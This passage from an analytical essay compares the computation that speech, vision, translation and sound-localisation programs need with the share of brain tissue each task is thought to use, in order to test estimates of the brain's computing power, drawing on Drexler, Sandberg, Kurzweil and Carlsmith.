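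The comparison leaves out training, as the chess comparison did. Drexler estimates that training such a speech system takes roughly 10^19 operations. With the same amount of computation, the finished system could transcribe one voice for more than 300 years.

### Speech recognition and very high brain estimates

A rough fraction is more useful for ruling out extreme estimates than for setting a budget. In *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) used speech recognition to argue against an extreme estimate by the physicist Lawrence Krauss. Krauss had argued that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts of power. Sandberg calculated that 10 terawatts would support 4 × 10^20 operations per second at an average of 25 billionths of a joule per operation, or about 10^22 with more efficient graphics chips.

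Graphics chips could already transcribe speech fairly well. Sandberg puts their performance at around 10^11 FLOP/s, which is 10^-11 of Krauss's implied figure. Speech recognition may take only a small part of a brain, Sandberg replied, but "it is hardly 10^-11 of a brain," which would be one neuron in a brain of 100 billion.

The argument doesn't need a good estimate of how much of the brain a task uses. Suppose only that speech recognition uses at least a millionth of the brain, or 1.5 cubic millimetres. If the brain's method is about as efficient as that of a program running at 10^11 FLOP/s, the whole brain performs at most 10^17 FLOP/s. An estimate of 10^22 FLOP/s would still be far too high even if the assumed fraction were wrong by a factor of 1,000.

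But the condition about economy matters, because emulating the neurons that recognize speech could take far more computation than recognizing speech, just as simulating a chip takes more than running its program. Sandberg's argument is therefore evidence against 10^22 as the computing power needed to get the brain's results, but it doesn't settle whether an emulation would need that much.

Sandberg himself warns against assuming that a person and a machine need the same resources for a mental task. Adding a thousand numbers takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour, because people represent numbers much more redundantly and take seconds over each step. He regards the brain's use of resources as proof that a system can be that efficient, and thinks other systems could be far more or far less efficient. Speech recognition could therefore need little computing because the program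 has a better method than the brain, in which case we can infer little from it about how much the tissue computes.

### Images, translation and the location of sounds

Drexler made two further comparisons with neural networks from Google. Inception, which sorted pictures into 1,000 classes about as well as people do, needed about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten pictures a second. Drexler compared this with 1% of the visual cortex, and he took the whole visual cortex to be at least a tenth of the brain. Google's translation system needed about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence a second. He thought people might use as much as 1% of the brain's activity on the vocabulary, grammar and idiom involved, leaving aside any broader understanding. Both comparisons give 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain.

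He also suggested reducing Moravec's estimate from 10^14 to less than 10^13, because a retina in use is probably more active than the same volume of ordinary brain tissue. Correcting the retina's size lowers the estimate by a similar amount, for an unrelated reason.

Drexler concluded that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s probably has at least ten times the brain's computing power. Anyone who disagrees would have to believe that seeing, transcribing and translating all use implausibly small fractions of the brain. He later conceded that the fraction combines several imprecise comparisons into one number, but he still considered the conclusion robust and thought language models had strengthened it.

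A rough fraction is good enough for his purpose. He thought a fraction outside the range from 0.001 to 0.1 would be hard to defend for the early stages of vision. With a program that needs 10^10 FLOP/s, this range puts the brain between 10^11 and 10^13 FLOP/s, well below 10^15. Someone setting a compute budget would face the same hundredfold uncertainty but would not have that margin.

Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to hearing. In his 2005 estimate, which Carlsmith lists but did not check, software by the engineer Lloyd Watts needs 10^11 calculations per second to work out where sounds come from. Kurzweil equated this with the work of 0.1% of the brain and so got 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain, the same as Moravec's figure.

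Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* describes Watts's model as covering about 15 brain regions that process sound. Watts compared its performance with human hearing in psychoacoustic tests, which measure what listeners can detect and tell apart. In *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience* (2007), he described his aim as "a machine that can hear like a human being." According to the abstract of a talk, *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway* (Watts, 2012), by 2003 computer models could run the processes of the inner ear and the auditory brainstem separately, in real time and at nearly biological resolution. Researchers were still working out which parts of the cortex separate mixed sounds.

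Watts's software needs 100 times as much computing power as Deep Speech 2, although Kurzweil and Drexler assigned both tasks a thousandth of the brain. This may be because Watts wanted to reproduce stages of human hearing, while Baidu needed only the right words. A program that imitates the tissue more closely will usually need more computation, and so lead to a higher estimate for the brain.

A much simpler program can locate a single clear sound by comparing its arrival times at two microphones. A sound from one side reaches the far ear up to about 0.7 milliseconds late. Suppose the program samples each microphone 100,000 times a second, or every 10 microseconds. Some neurons in owls respond to differences even smaller than that. Trying every delay from 0.7 milliseconds one way to 0.7 the other means testing 141 delays, with one multiplication and one addition for each sample:

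2 × 100,000 × 141 ≈ 2.8 × 10^7 operations per second.

This invented program would need less than a three-thousandth of the computing power of Watts's software, but it could not reliably locate sounds amid echoes or when several people talked at once. The computing power needed to locate sounds depends on which of these conditions the program has to handle.

The next table gives a compute budget for each comparison. The last two columns show the assumed fraction multiplied by Moravec's 10^14 and by 8.6 × 10^12, the figure based on the retina's measured size.

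| Task and program | Program (operations per second) | Assumed fraction of brain | Implied whole-brain figure | Budget, Moravec's figure | Budget, measured retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech, Deep Speech 2 | 10^9 | 0.1% | 10^12 | 10^11 | 8.6 × 10^9 |
| Classifying images, Inception | 10^10 | 0.1% | 10^13 | 10^11 | 8.6 × 10^9 |
| Translating text, Google's system | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 | 10^12 | 8.6 × 10^10 |
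| Locating sounds, Watts's software | 10^11 | 0.1% | 10^14 | 10^11 | 8.6 × 10^9 |

With the measured retina, every budget is within a factor of 12 of what the program needs. This match looks much closer than the one for chess, where the same method's budget for 50 cubic centimetres of tissue is about 4,000 times the 68 MIPS on which Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating. But the fractions are round guesses, and each could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Each row also relies on a single program, and comparing several programs for the same task changes the result.

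### Image classification and the visual cortex

Carlsmith examined vision in more detail, using EfficientNet-B2, a network that needs about 10^9 FLOPs per image. Its five best guesses include the right label about 95% of the time, which is roughly human accuracy on the same test. People can recognize about ten images a second, so a network that matches that speed needs 10^10 FLOP/s, as in Drexler's example.

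He then varied his assumptions about how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes into something like image classification, and about how much larger the network would have to be to classify images as well as people do in every respect.

| Estimate | Part of visual cortex used | Fraction of whole brain, by neurons | Increase in network's computation | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
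| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.3% | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The estimates all start from the same network but differ by a factor of up to 30,000. Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up" and treats the results as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, based on neurons and synapses, is not far too low.

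His main doubt concerns what the visual cortex does. Experiments on mice have shown that neurons in V1, the first cortical area to process images, also respond to the animal's own movements and to where it thinks it is in a maze. In a study of 307 neurons in monkeys' V1, the picture on display explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of them. For that half, the average was about 28%. An image-classifying network could account for about half of the explainable part, so

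0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.07,

or 7% of the variation in V1 as a whole. This is some help in choosing a fraction, but variation in firing is not the same thing as computation. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. "At least a millionth" sounds like a safe answer, yet it is unclear that the question has one.

He also doubted that the network matched people. The usual test has 1,000 categories, while people can probably recognize more than 10,000, including particular objects such as their own mug. Image classifiers' accuracy fell by 40 to 45% when researchers tested them on photographs from a new collection. A later network did considerably better, but it needed about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. Marking where each object is takes more work than naming the main one, and a leading network for that task in 2020 used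 300 times as many operations per image. In one experiment, however, networks were slightly more accurate than people at naming objects shown for a fifth of a second, provided the images resembled those in training.

A single region may also not be representative of the rest of the brain. Carlsmith raises this problem mainly about the retina, but it applies to V1 too. In one comparison in chimpanzees, neurons were between 1.2 and 3.5 times as dense in V1 as in the other cortical areas. Scaling up from V1 by neuron count will therefore give a different answer from scaling up by volume.

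A LessWrong post, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, compares the whole of V1 with CoAtNet-7, a much larger classifier that uses 2.6 × 10^12 FLOPs per image. With ten images a second and 280 million neurons in V1, the result is

2.6 × 10^13 × (86 billion ÷ 280 million) ≈ 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain.

Scaling by volume instead, using the post's figure of 11 cubic centimetres for V1, would give about 3.5 × 10^15. The post's author came to think that the comparison failed, because V1 does much more than classify still pictures. The eye has 120 million rods, the cells that detect dim light, while the network's input has about 250,000 pixels. The visual system also has to combine blurred glimpses from a moving eye and follow changes over time. The author had hoped to use hearing as well, but found the numbers harder to get and judged that speech programs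 could not yet follow one voice in a crowd as people do.

A budget based on V1's volume doesn't require guessing a fraction of a region. At Moravec's rate, V1's 11 cubic centimetres give a budget of about 740,000 MIPS, or 7.4 × 10^11 instructions per second. EfficientNet-B2 needs about a seventieth of that, while CoAtNet-7 needs 35 times as much. With the measured retina, the budget is 6.3 × 10^10, about six times what the smaller network needs and a four-hundredth of what the larger one needs. A person could therefore support either version of the estimate by choosing a suitable network. The two networks differ by a factor of 2,600 in computation per image, so even a perfect measurement of V1 could not predict how much computation both need.

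### Assigning compute to tasks without measuring tissue

Economists who model automation need compute requirements for a wide range of tasks, and for most of them no one has measured what share of the brain the task uses. *GATE* instead assumes that AI systems automate a growing fraction of the tasks people do for a living as the computing power available for training and running those systems grows. It takes this approach from earlier work by Moravec and by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

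A brain-based estimate may help such a modeller decide how much computing power would be enough for everything people do, but it doesn't show how the requirements for easier tasks are distributed below that level. *GATE* lets users change the requirement for full automation, and acknowledges that its simple set of tasks ignores distinctions such as manual versus mental work. An error about one task may matter little in a model of the whole economy, but it matters a great deal to someone building a chess program. The model also offers no way to look up how much computing power chess needs.

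### When a tissue budget is informative

A compute budget based on neural tissue is most informative when the tissue does little besides the task. The retina comes closest to this. For speech and vision, whoever makes the estimate has to guess what fraction of a brain region to count.

It also helps to know what information the tissue receives and what it has to produce. Both are clear for sound location, at least with one source in a quiet place, because the input is the sound at two ears and the output is a direction. The output of V1 is much harder to describe. Without such a description, a programmer can't tell whether a program does all of the tissue's work or a small part of it.

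Finally, the program has to perform to the same standard as the tissue. Even for the retina, estimates differ by a factor of up to 100,000 depending on which standard is used.

| Task | Dedicated tissue | Known input and output | Program held to the same standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | Partly: the hearing and language areas also do other work | Yes, for sound into text | Partly: similar accuracy, but without the rest of what a listener does |
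| Locating sounds | Partly: early stages are specialized, but separating mixed sounds involves the cortex | Yes, for one clear source | Partly: Watts tested the model against human listeners |
| Classifying images | Partly: the visual cortex is mostly for seeing, but not for this one task | Input yes, output no | Only on a limited set of categories and pictures |
| Playing chess | No | Yes: a position and a legal move | Yes, when rating, opponents and time per move match |

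Chess does better than the senses on the last two conditions, but it lacks dedicated tissue.

This problem remains even for a smaller part of the game, such as counting knights and bishops, the task Bilalić and colleagues gave their experts. Moravec's rate gives the two small pattern-recognition areas they found a budget of 40,000 MIPS, or 4 × 10^10 instructions in one second. A program that receives the board as a list of 64 squares could count the pieces in about 256 instructions, at four per square.

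The budget is more than 100 million times too high, partly because the program receives the names of the pieces and can ignore the familiar arrangements that the two areas seem to recognize. A program that started from a picture of the board and recognized the same arrangements would be a fairer comparison, but it would do work that an ordinary chess program doesn't need.
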